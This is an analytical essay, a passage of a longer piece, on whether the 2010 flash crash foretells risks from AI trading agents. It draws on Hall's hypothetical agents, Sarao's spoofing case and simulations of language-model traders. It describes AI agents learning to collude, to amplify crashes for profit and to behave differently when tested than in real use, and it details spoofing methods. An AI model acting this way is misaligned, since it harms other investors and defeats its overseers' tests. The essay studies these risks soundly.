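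Val is brittle, though it has no bad intentions. Hall compares it to an image classifier that correctly identified a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with great confidence after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to see. A tiny change in prices might flip Val from "buy" to "strong sell", and its managers would struggle to tell whether it had made a mistake or found something real. Val could also fail because the world had changed since its training. Hall cites the precedent of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which almost collapsed in 1998 after the Asian and Russian financial crises.

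Once firms agree on the best model, none has much reason to pay for a different one. Their Vals' failures are then correlated, so when one fails, the others do too. Hall suspects that markets are diverse partly because human traders can take in only so much, and that this diversity helps markets absorb surprises.

"Flo" trades on the flow of other people's orders, studying what other traders are about to do and what constrains them. If a share is already cheap but more forced selling is on the way, Val buys and Flo sells. Hall imagines training Flo in a market full of other learning agents, where it might learn to collude with them because cooperation is often profitable in a repeated game. It might also learn that it profits from sudden shifts in supply and demand, which would give it a reason to make them larger or more frequent. At the extreme, Flo would learn that it profits most from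 instability.

Hall gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the incentive could arise. Suppose the price of a share falls by $1 for every 1,000 sold and rises by $1 for every 1,000 bought. Bad news has taken the price from $100 to $95, and other funds have standing orders to sell 5,000 shares if it falls to $93. Flo borrows 2,000 shares and sells them at an average of $94, which brings the price down to $93. The funds' orders then push it to $88. Flo buys back 2,000 shares at an average of $89, returns them and keeps $10,000. The price ends at $90 instead of $95. Without the funds' orders, Flo would have sold and bought back at the same average price and made nothing, so its whole profit comes from triggering the funds' sales.

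Now suppose Flo's owner limits it to borrowing 3,000 shares. On a quiet day, with the price at $100, Flo would have to sell 7,000 to reach the trigger, so it leaves the funds alone. The trade becomes possible only after a shock has pushed the price most of the way to the trigger. This fits Hall's warning that the incentive might stay hidden on any normal day and appear suddenly in a crisis. A supervisor who watched Flo for a year of calm trading would see nothing wrong. These calculations leave out buyers attracted by a low price, and enough of them would turn Flo's trade into a loss.

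Hall himself groups flash crashes with Val. In discussing correlation, he cites them as cases where similar risk limits led high-frequency firms into a self-reinforcing wave of selling, and he worries that algorithms with much larger positions could do the same. The 2010 selling program was far simpler than Val and did not estimate what anything was worth, but it failed as Val would, by following its rule in conditions the rule did not suit. The standard account doesn't require a program that gained from the crash and tried to enlarge it. The division isn't entirely clean, because Hall notes that high-frequency algorithms already try to predict other traders' orders over short periods, sometimes by sending small orders to see what happens.

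The 2010 flash crash is therefore a fair small-scale preview of a market full of Vals, but not of a market with even a few large Flos, because the size of the shock would then depend partly on what the Flos stood to gain.

### Hall's caveats and remedies

Hall said he was describing possible future systems, not anything he saw in markets in 2024. He cited a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that proprietary trading firms used machine learning widely but mostly in simple forms, to analyse things like recent price trends and the balance of orders. He also acknowledged that AI traders could turn out to be as diverse as human ones, or could make markets more resilient at first and less resilient later.

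His remedies for Val are mostly engineering: long training that includes deliberately misleading examples, trials in simulated markets with many agents, limits on risk and losses, and human oversight with a kill switch. The loss limits have benefits but can also contribute to crashes, since Hall himself attributes flash crashes partly to shared stop-loss practices. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a common stop-loss made the fall far worse.

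Flo would need something more, because the problem lies in which actions its training reinforced. Hall suggests adapting a method that Anthropic published in 2022, in which developers train a model to follow a written "constitution". Regulators or exchanges could add their own rule books to that text. Stress tests would then check for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. Firms would have to repeat the tests, because a model can lose earlier training or change under the influence of other agents.

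As Hall recognises, it is hard to distinguish an agent that values following the rules from one that values not getting caught. Premise 5 applies to tests as well as to crashes, because a clean test result is weak evidence if the agent behaves differently when it is not being tested. In The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, Breeden refers to evidence that some models behave differently in testing and in real use. Limits that apply whatever an agent has learned, such as a cap on its position, do not depend on the test result. But in the example above, a cap of 3,000 shares prevented Flo's trade only until the shock arrived.

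### From 2024 to November 2026

Hall later warned of the same dangers but with a different emphasis. *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring* (Gerace, 2025) reports that Hall told a parliamentary committee on 15 October 2025 that AI in finance did not yet pose a systemic risk but needed constant vigilance. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the journalist Les Commons, lists potential risks raised at the same hearing, including closer links between important parts of the financial system and herding, which is a danger of the Val type.

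By November 2026, according to Jakubowski, Hall was warning that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the market's liquidity. In 2024, he had already described collusion as one of Flo's dangers and said that both Val and Flo could amplify a shock. He had also mentioned the threat to liquidity, but as a result of collusion in one simulation, and it is now reported as a separate danger. As reported, his emphasis has shifted from agents that react alike towards agents that may learn to profit at the market's expense.

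### Exploiting a crash and starting one

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state the objection to the analogy after a short account of the 2010 crash, adapted from Hammond and colleagues. They point out that the programs involved were algorithms, not AI agents. They write that autonomous agents would probably have "even more flexible means of exploiting such situations" and might trigger instability strategically.

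Exploiting a crash more flexibly and triggering one strategically are separate claims that need different evidence. To exploit a crash, an agent only has to find profitable trades in a disturbance that someone else started, as Flo did with the bad news. To trigger one, it would have to recognise that a calm market was fragile, have enough money to set off a crash, and be able to get out at a profit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues present their remark as an expectation, in a paper that deliberately looks ahead to threats few people have yet observed. Elsewhere they use the 2010 crash as a direct precedent, in which trading algorithms that each pursued a narrow profit signal together brought down a market. They seem to regard the crash as a real example of the danger that understates it, which is easier to defend than rejecting the analogy outright.

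### Whether an agent would have such a goal

The argument so far is about what a capable agent could do. It doesn't show that any agent will have a goal that a crash would serve. Firms have strong reasons to avoid building such an agent, since most investors lose money in a crash, manipulating markets is illegal, and regulators hold a firm's managers responsible for what its algorithms do. Brunnermeier's caution that many current agents do not simply maximise one score also applies here. A model trained to obey the law might not make Flo's trade even if it identified the opportunity.

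It is also unclear when such agents will start trading. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders don't expect them soon, partly because of the risk that an agent will go rogue. Traders have a stake in how soon machines replace them, but surveys also show that most firms limit their agents' autonomy. According to Business Quarter, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 22% of firms had agents with "conditional autonomy", a step below the broad autonomy that only 2% allowed. Those figures cover financial firms' use of agents in general, not just in trading.

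The reply is that an ordinary instruction to make money may be enough, without any goal about crashes. In the example above, Flo sells because selling pays, and its objective includes nothing about crashes or the funds whose orders it sets off. Simulations lend this some support. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that learning traders could sustain collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent, and Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes planning traders that learned to create and exploit bubbles. Regulators also take the possibility seriously. Barr warned in his November remarks, according to CNA, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets.

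If the reply is right, much of the law relies on the wrong evidence. Goldstein (2026) points out, in slides for a European Central Bank forum, that authorities detect collusion among people by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and AI traders may reach the same outcome without either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish harm that a human operator asked for from harm that comes from a badly chosen reward or a learned habit. The damage may look the same, but restricting who can use an agent helps only with the first kind, while the second calls for changing the reward or monitoring what the agent has learned.

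The reply does not show that every profit-seeking agent would enlarge a crash, because the effect depends on the market and the rules as well as on the agent. To profit from enlarging one, Flo needs a position big enough to move the price, other traders whose sales it can set off, and a way to close that position before buyers return. If Flo takes fines into account, the trade is not worth making when the expected fine is larger than the expected profit. Val also seeks profit, but when it works as intended, it steadies the market by buying what has become too cheap.

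Relying on ordinary profit-seeking also weakens the case against the analogy, because the motive is not new. The trading firms of 2010 wanted to make money too, and human traders hunted for one another's stop-loss orders long before anyone used a neural network to do it. Hall concedes that people already have Flo's incentive in principle, and that regulators deal with it through rules against market abuse. The case for a new kind of danger therefore has to rest on how much better an agent would be at finding such opportunities, and how much harder its behavior would be for a supervisor to notice.

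## The view that trading programs already served goals and exploited delay

The line between the goal-free programs of 2010 and the goal-directed agents of today may be too sharp if human traders were hunting one another's stop-loss orders long before neural networks. People at trading firms decided what each program would do, watched what it earned and rewrote it when a rival found a way to beat it. Many of these programs made money because other traders were slower. On this view, critics of the flash crash comparison are comparing a whole AI agent with only part of a trading operation, because they leave out the people who did the planning.

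### Picking off a stale quote

Latency arbitrage is the clearest example of profiting from delay. Suppose a share worth £10.00 trades on two exchanges. A dealer on the second exchange has a standing offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, so he earns £10 when an ordinary customer accepts it. Then a large purchase on the first exchange pushes buyers' bids there up to £10.05. Anyone watching both exchanges can see that the dealer's offer is out of date, or "stale". He sends a message to cancel it at the same moment as a faster firm sends one to accept it. If the firm's message arrives first, the firm buys 1,000 shares at £10.01, sells them on the first exchange at £10.05 and makes £40 at the dealer's expense.

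The dealer needs four ordinary sales to make up for that loss, so he breaks even if one sale in five goes to a "sniper" of this kind. If only one in ten did, he could break even by asking £10.005. Sniping therefore raises the price that ordinary customers pay, even though they take no part in the races.

These races are hard to measure because a message that arrives too late does not appear in the order book. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, including the failed attempts. The data covered the shares of 350 large companies in autumn 2015. NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, gives the total as 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

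The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of races lost money when measured one second later, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Across all trading, races cost about £42 for every £1 million traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. These firms took about 80% of the quotes traded in races but supplied only 42% of them, so much of the money came from slower participants.

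People planned for these races well in advance. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in a 2011 London Review of Books essay that the fastest fibre-optic route he knew of from Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange's computers in New Jersey took about 16 milliseconds. Firms therefore paid up to $10,000 a month for a single rack of space beside those computers. By 2019, one of his interviewees had heard of a firm that could respond in 42 billionths of a second, according to PERC's review of his book *Trading at the Speed of Light*.

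Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in the 2010 data, so trading programs appear to have exploited delay before people worried about AI agents doing so.

But the delay that trading programs exploited was mostly that of slower trading systems. According to MacKenzie, a person needs 140 milliseconds to react to a sudden sound, which is 14,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race between programs. Critics of the analogy worry about an agent that exploits the time people take to respond. That delay doesn't help a sniping program, because its trade is legal and nobody is trying to stop it.

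The proposed remedy for sniping is encouraging, though, because it removes the reward for speed whatever a firm wants and however cleverly it plans. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all together, so a lead of a few microseconds gives no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs which eliminate latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%.

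### Programs that hunt other programs

Sniping takes speed but little cunning, whereas some other programs that MacKenzie's essay describes were built to find and exploit other programs. The most common execution algorithm at the time set how much to trade in each period based on the volumes traded in the same period on previous days. Regular behavior like this leaves a pattern. The economists Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar found that activity in US shares peaked 10 to 30 milliseconds after the start of each second, and MacKenzie thinks this almost certainly came from execution algorithms that divide time into fixed intervals.

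An "algo-sniffing" program detects a large buyer of this kind, buys the shares first and sells them to that buyer at a profit. Institutions that lost money this way were furious, and firms began selling "anti-gaming" features that made the institutions' orders harder to recognise. One New York broker told MacKenzie that he saw nothing evil in sniffing, because a trader who hides a large order is morally no better than one who tries to find it.

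Neither program in such a contest has to plan or learn while it runs. The people on each side do the planning, studying the other side's program and changing their own.

Some programs also deceive. In *How Algorithms Interact*, a later paper, MacKenzie argues that trading programs affect one another mainly through the order book, where they read and place orders. A spoofer can therefore mislead them by filling the book with fake orders. MacKenzie wrote in 2011 that it was very hard to tell how much spoofing there was. In 2015, US prosecutors published one spoofer's emails.

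### What Navinder Sarao asked his programmers to build

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his home in west London. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015), he told a programmer in January 2009 that his automated trading program had to work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". A few days later he explained that he wanted to spoof the price down once he had sold contracts.

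He kept asking for changes over the following months. He wanted to vary the size of his orders easily, because people would catch on if he always used the same sizes. He complained that other traders were hitting his fake orders, which cost him money, and he asked for a function that would cancel an order when the price came close. In May he wrote that a new version was still too slow. In June he asked the company that supplied his trading software for the cancelling function.

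The resulting technique, which prosecutors call dynamic layering, typically placed about five large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible but were very unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy supply, and the price tended to fall. Sarao, who had already sold, could then buy back at a lower price.

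In one run on 27 April 2010, the program offered 2,700 contracts in five orders, when the average market order was for about seven contracts. It changed these orders about 1,961 times in under seven minutes, and then Sarao cancelled them without having sold any. The price fell from about 1,200 to 1,192 during the run, though some of the fall might have happened without him. He repeated this about sixty times that day and made a net profit of $821,389 from his E-mini trades.

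By the definitions used here, Sarao's program was a fixed strategy and Sarao was a goal-directed agent. When other traders spoiled one method by trading against his fake orders, he looked for another.

He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and one count of spoofing. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted placing thousands of orders he never meant to fill, to mislead other traders, and unlawfully gaining at least $12.87 million. He had switched on the layering program 3,653 times.

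### Sarao's disputed part in the crash

On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the layering program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. By the end, his fake sell orders nearly equaled all the buy orders in the book in volume. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts them at 20–29% of the sell side and reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The CFTC and SEC had named that imbalance as one reason liquidity disappeared.

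He cancelled the layered orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steep fall began, which weakens the case for blaming him for the crash. The timing doesn't clear him, because the imbalance might already have driven buyers away, and because he also placed about 135 other large sell orders between 1:33 and 2:45 and cancelled nearly all of them.

The more important disagreement is over whether such orders move prices much. Experts for the US government found that large imbalances far from the current price had significant effects on later prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this on the full order book for various days and found little or no relationship, and any effects they did find were minuscule. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. But they acknowledge that if other programs were looking for imbalances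 deep in the book and withdrew when they found one, nobody can now rule out that Sarao's orders helped set off the crash.

Their analysis came out ten months before Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty. His plea settled what he had done, but it did not show what the market would have done without him. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency trading, algorithmic finance and the Flash Crash*, mentions the plea and still calls Sarao's role in the crash contested.

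Even if Sarao had no effect on the crash, he was manipulating the E-mini market that afternoon with a goal and a plan. He made a net profit of $879,018 from E-mini trades that day. He did best when markets were volatile, and wrote in 2012 that he had made most of his fortune on no more than twenty days of trading. He is a human predecessor of Jonathan Hall's imaginary Flo, which learns to profit from instability, although nothing in the court documents shows that Sarao tried to cause a crash.

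### A slow loop and a fast one

These operations can be described as two loops. In the slow loop, people look at results, think about what went wrong and revise the program over days, weeks or months. In the fast loop, the program reads the market and sends orders according to its current rule. The Conversation's *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people* describes the same division of labour, in which people design the strategies but the algorithms trade without human intervention once live.

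Sarao's case shows how far apart the loops can be, and how much slower law enforcement was than either of them.

| Step | Who or what acted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the fake orders after a price change | The program | Usually under half a second |
| One run, from switching on to switching off | Sarao, with a mouse | About 7 minutes for one run on 6 May 2010, over 2 hours for another |
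| Revising the program | Sarao and his programmers | Weeks to months |
| Arresting Sarao after the flash crash | US and British authorities | Nearly 5 years |

The second row shows that the loops can overlap. Sarao did not change the program's rule while it ran, but he chose when to run the program. He also spoofed by hand, with orders for 2,000 contracts that he mostly cancelled within two seconds. The gap was wider at high-frequency firms, because their programs responded in microseconds, too fast for a person to make choices between trades.

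The two-loop account weakens the premise that nothing in the 2010 programs' rules depended on what anyone might do to stop them, which is part of the case against the analogy. As far as anyone knows, the premise is true of the program that sold 75,000 contracts. It is less true of Sarao's program, because he asked for variable order sizes to keep others from recognising what he was doing. He adapted to a defence in the slow loop, and the program then carried out the adaptation.

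### Does it matter that the planners were slow?

Critics of the analogy can accept this and still point to a difference. The trading programs of 2010 served people's goals, but those people planned at human speed, and the authorities could find and prosecute them. An AI agent might plan as fast as it acts, and there might be nobody to prosecute.

The first half of this reply is partly right. When the exchange paused the E-mini for five seconds, a person had almost no time to think of a new strategy and no time to have a programmer write one. But a planner who knows about a safeguard in advance can prepare for it. Any firm that knew how the exchange's stop logic worked could have written a program months earlier with different rules for trading before, during and after a pause.

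The same applies to Flo's trade in the earlier example, which made money only after a shock brought the price close to other funds' standing sell orders. Someone who thought of this trade in advance could write it as a fixed rule: if the price is within two dollars of the probable level of those orders, sell; once they are filled, buy back. The program would need no goal of its own and could wait years for the right conditions.

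Human slowness therefore protects well against plans improvised during a crash but does little against plans prepared beforehand. It would matter most if a crash did not go as the planner expected. A fixed program would keep following its rule or stop after its trade failed, and its owner would need time to understand what had happened. A goal-directed agent could try something else during the same crash. Its speed would depend on how fast it could plan, though a language-model agent could also write fast programs to act for it.

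The second half of the reply, about prosecution, looks weaker. The exchange contacted Sarao in March 2009 about suspicious orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. It sent him a written notice dated on or about 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, that such orders had to be in good faith. Later that month he told his broker that he had called the exchange and been rude. In July he assured a German exchange that he entered and deleted every order by hand. British authorities arrested him on 21 April 2015, according to the CFTC (2016), and the court found that his attempts at manipulation had continued until four days before. Prosecution punished him and may have deterred others, but he kept trying to manipulate the market for almost five years after the written notice.

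If an AI agent manipulated a market, there could still be someone to prosecute, because a person or firm would own the account and the law could hold them responsible. But the evidence of intent might disappear, as Goldstein warned about collusion. Prosecutors could quote Sarao's emails, whereas a firm that used an agent might have none like them. An agent that writes out its plans could leave a fuller record than Sarao did, but only if someone kept it, and a model's written explanation of why it acted is not always reliable.

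### Systems that find their own rules

Some trading firms have already handed part of the slow loop to machines. Borch and Min (2022), in *Machine learning and social action in markets*, distinguish two generations of automated trading. First-generation systems follow rules that people wrote, while second-generation systems use machine learning to develop their own rules from patterns in data. They based the distinction on 213 interviews, 94 of them with people at firms that used machine learning, and on observation of one such firm.

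Tyler Capital, a London company with about fifty staff, works this way. It trades mostly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reports that the firm has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. Its staff used to think of a strategy and then code it, but now they feed data to a system that comes up with the strategies. They also take measures to prevent the system from manipulating the market.

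These measures reflect how the problem has changed. Sarao knew he was spoofing because it was his idea. A firm whose system has found a profitable pattern of placing and cancelling orders would first have to work out whether the pattern amounts to spoofing. In a separate study of trading firms in the journal *Technology in Society*, Borch found that people lack insight into how and why certain learning systems produce their rules. He argues that this worsens an old problem in finance, how to make sure an agent acts as the person it works for would want.

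A second-generation system is not necessarily an adaptive agent, because a firm can train it, test the resulting rule and then keep that rule fixed while it trades. People in the slow loop would still decide when to retrain the system and whether to use the result, but they would no longer write the rule and might not understand it.

It is harder to say how common such systems are. ScienceNordic reports that a growing number of firms have supplemented or replaced their first-generation algorithms since the mid-2010s, but Min and Borch found that most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still followed instructions that people had defined. In June 2026 the University of Copenhagen (2026) announced Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which draws on more than a decade of fieldwork. The announcement describes firms that now build models to generate the strategies, including some that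 their own designers cannot understand.

These sources are good evidence that the change is under way. But none of them gives the share of firms or of trading volume involved, and an announcement for a book on the subject is likely to stress what is new. It would be a mistake to assume that learning systems now dominate markets, or that trading programs have not changed since 2010.

### Comparing an agent with a whole firm

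A trading firm and its programs, taken together, have goals and change their behaviour when something stops working, as an AI agent does. The two differ in how quickly they can revise a plan and how easily outsiders can discover what the plan was.

On this view, market history is also more useful for learning how safeguards fare against planners, even if the planners took months over each move. For years, firms studied one another's programs and looked for weaknesses in the rules. In response, institutions disguised their orders, Congress banned spoofing by name later in 2010, and several exchanges proposed "speed bumps", short delays meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders.

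However, little of that history is about crashes, and a firm acts as a single goal-directed agent only while its people can steer its programs. On 1 August 2012, dormant code at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began running and sent out millions of orders that nobody at the firm wanted. Min and Borch report that Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought it.

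Knight had a goal, as Waddell & Reed did in 2010, but the programs sending their orders did not. For the minutes when those programs were trading, they alone are the right comparison for an AI agent, so the critics' contrast between fixed programs and adaptive agents applies. That contrast does not always make the agent look more dangerous. An agent that shared Waddell & Reed's goal might have recognised that it should stop selling, though the same ability would let an agent with a different goal recognise other people's forced sales as an opportunity.

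Min and Borch think even the firm is too small a unit for understanding crashes. They recommend that trading firms learn from organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. But they warn that careful firms can together make a market less stable, as happened in 2010 when firms paused their own systems.

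## Do learning traders exploit instability without being told to?

At most trading firms, people find a profitable strategy and a program carries it out. Critics of the flash crash comparison think a learning agent could find the strategy itself, given only an instruction to make money. Jonathan Hall's Flo, an imaginary trading agent, would do this. Economists have since tested actual learning programs and language models in simulated markets.

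Three behaviors are easy to confuse in these results. An agent might adapt to other traders, profit from instability, or cause instability in order to profit. Any competent trader adapts. An agent that caused instability in order to profit would be very different from the selling program of 2010, which had nothing to gain from the fall it helped to cause.

### Fifteen models forecast a price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed 15 language models in a market that economists had designed for a 2008 laboratory experiment with people. Each market has six agents and lasts 50 periods. Every agent advises a pension fund, and its only task is to forecast the price of a share. The higher the forecast, the more the fund buys, so the forecasts determine the price:

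price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the share's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest the fund could earn at a bank. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3) / 1.05 = 60, so the forecast comes true. That price is the share's fundamental value, the price its dividends justify.

Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 80, and all six agents expect the price to keep rising by 10 a period. They forecast 100 for the next period, which makes the current price 103 / 1.05, or about 98. The price has therefore risen by 18 instead of the 10 they expected, so a steeper forecast will look sensible next time. Economists call this positive feedback. Dividing by 1.05 pulls the price slightly back towards 60, and forecasts cannot exceed 1,000, though agents learn of this cap only if they try to exceed it.

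An agent earns 1,300 points for an exact forecast and nothing for one that is off by 7 or more. It knows the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, the other agents' forecasts or how many other agents there are.

When all six agents ran on the same model, the outcome depended heavily on which model it was. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods. Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Five of six human groups had produced a bubble. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash settled at or very close to the fundamental price, and Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. The other seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

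Reasoning did not always make markets calmer. Qwen3-14B, which can run with step-by-step reasoning on or off, formed no bubbles in 40 runs with reasoning off and formed them in all 20 runs with it on. This is probably because reasoning changes how the model extrapolates prices. When it was told to look for curves and growth rates in the price, with reasoning still off, it formed bubbles in 52% of 40 runs. Across the 15 models, the weakest tended to extrapolate too weakly to start a bubble, while the most capable calculated that the share was worth 60. The bubbles came from models of intermediate capability that extrapolated strongly.

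More reasoning can therefore destabilise a market, but this doesn't show that any model was trying to. The agents lost points in the bubbles, because a wildly moving price is hard to forecast to within 7.

### A capable model among trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues also put six different models into one market. Only two of them had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs, sometimes after a long calm. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have contributed, because the price rose well beyond 650, and the other four models could not have pushed it much above that level if these two had kept forecasting 60.

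The researchers tested how such a model adapts by placing one at a time among five Qwen3-14B agents, which reliably follow trends. The table shows average points per period and the average shape of the bubbles.

| Sixth agent | Its earnings | Each Qwen agent's earnings | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | not given | not given | 6.6 | 8.6 |
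| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Both newcomers started by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when forecasting 60 earned them little. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, earned less than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles slower. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to estimate what the others would forecast and based its own forecast on that. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles sharper, mostly by hastening the collapse, although prices halved even faster in the human experiment, in about three periods. So adapting to trend-followers is not always profitable and does not always increase volatility.

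Gemini-3-Flash did not profit from the instability either. In a market of six Gemini-3-Flash agents, every forecast was exact and each agent earned about 1,300 points a period. Among the trend-followers, it earned less than half that, so it also lost from the instability, though less than its rivals did. The rule for awarding points makes this almost certain, because a steady price is the easiest to forecast.

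Gemini-3-Flash also had an advantage over the Qwen agents because it could identify the 2008 experiment from its instructions and sometimes used the price formula, which nobody had given it. This makes the result weaker evidence of skill at reading a market. But an agent in a real market might also know things its rivals do not.

### Joining a bubble knowingly

An agent that trades shares, instead of only forecasting their prices, can make money from a bubble. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 language models in markets where agents could trade. Each market had 20 agents on the same model, or 24 split between two models, and ran for 20 periods after three practice periods. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and was told to maximise its own earnings. Cash earned 5% a period, and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. The average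 dividend was therefore 0.7, which gave a share a fundamental value of 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. An agent that pays 20 for a share overpays by 6 and can profit only if someone later pays even more.

Before placing orders, each agent wrote its plans and observations in private notes. During bubbles, the agents wrote about chasing momentum and "riding the bubble", which means buying overpriced shares in the hope of selling before the price falls. Ouyang and Sui found that the notes generally matched the agents' forecasts and trades, so they are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. They don't prove a motive, though, because language models learn from human writing about finance, where riding a bubble is a familiar idea. The agents shared other human habits, such as selling shares that had risen and keeping those that had fallen.

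The agents' instructions mattered as well. Prompts that discouraged particular biases made the bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made the bubbles larger.

These agents stated that they intended to profit from instability, which goes further than anything in *Machine Spirits*. But an agent that rides a bubble treats it as something already happening, even if its own purchases help to inflate it. The rules also banned selling borrowed shares, so no agent could bet on a crash as Flo would.

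Programs that learn by trial and error can arrive at similar behaviour without having read about it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a January 2026 paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which learning traders received imprecise information about an asset's value. In some market conditions the traders failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable, but in others they learned to ride bubbles together, which destabilised prices.

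### Two routes to collusion

The collusion that Dou and colleagues found among learning traders in 2025 can arise in two ways, and only one of them looks clever.

Their traders are Q-learners, programs that keep a table of the estimated payoff of every action in every situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

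Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. Its inputs are the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and sale price. It has no information about who else is trading.

An invented example shows what the traders could gain. Two traders know that an asset priced at £100 is worth £112. The price rises by £1 for every 1,000 units they buy between them, and both pay the final price.

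| Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 each | £106 | £18,000 each |
| 4,000 and 3,000 | £107 | £20,000 and £15,000 |
| 4,000 each | £108 | £16,000 each |

Both traders do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. One way to collude is to use a price trigger. Both hold back as long as the last price was near £106, and both buy 4,000 after a price of £107 or more. A trader who buys more while the other holds back gains £2,000 once, then loses £2,000 in each period until both hold back again. Economists have known since the 1980s that rational traders could sustain such a scheme.

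Q-learners develop a strategy that works like a threat, without understanding it or being programmed to make threats. Early in training, when the others are still trading largely at random, buying aggressively is profitable, so they all learn to do it. Their profits then shrink as they compete. Through occasional experiments, they learn that holding back is more profitable when the last price moved only moderately, but that trading aggressively is still the best response to a large move.

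A price trigger works only if traders can tell from prices what the others did. In the example, if unrelated orders moved the price by £5 in either direction, nobody could spot a £1 difference. The scheme also fails if too few investors trade regardless of news about the asset's value. The speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they know, so it is hard to tell from the price whether anyone departed from the scheme.

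In noisy markets the learners still made excess profits, but for a different reason. With £5 of noise, two traders who each buy 4,000 can each make anything from a £4,000 loss to a £36,000 profit, while two who each buy 3,000 make between £3,000 and £33,000. A learner that has bad luck with the aggressive strategy sharply lowers its estimate of the strategy's value and stops using it, so it never finds out that the estimate is too low. After good luck, it keeps using the strategy until further results correct the estimate. Only the pessimistic errors last, so all the learners become too cautious, which raises their profits. Dou and colleagues call the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and this biased learning "artificial stupidity".

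Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour: the traders make more than they would in competition, and each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by abandoning this behaviour. Brown's objection matters for whether anyone broke the law, but other investors face a less liquid market and less accurate prices either way.

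This work is weaker evidence about crashes than the word "collusion" suggests. The learners profit by adapting to one another, but they do so by trading less, and they gain from prices that stay wrong rather than prices that swing. Each asset also expires after one period, so nobody can push up a price and sell later. Dou and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept in an earlier version of the paper, and note that all the learners use the same algorithm with the same settings. Using identical learners makes collusion easier, though they do not think it is essential.

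### Learners that run from a sound fund

Excessive caution can also hurt the learners themselves. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between cashing in their shares and staying. Cashing in always pays 1. If nobody leaves, staying pays twice the strength of the economy, measured from 0 to 1, so a strength of 0.6 pays 1.2. But the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so if the other 29 all go, staying at that same strength pays only about 0.79. As in a bank run, each investor's best choice can depend on what the rest do.

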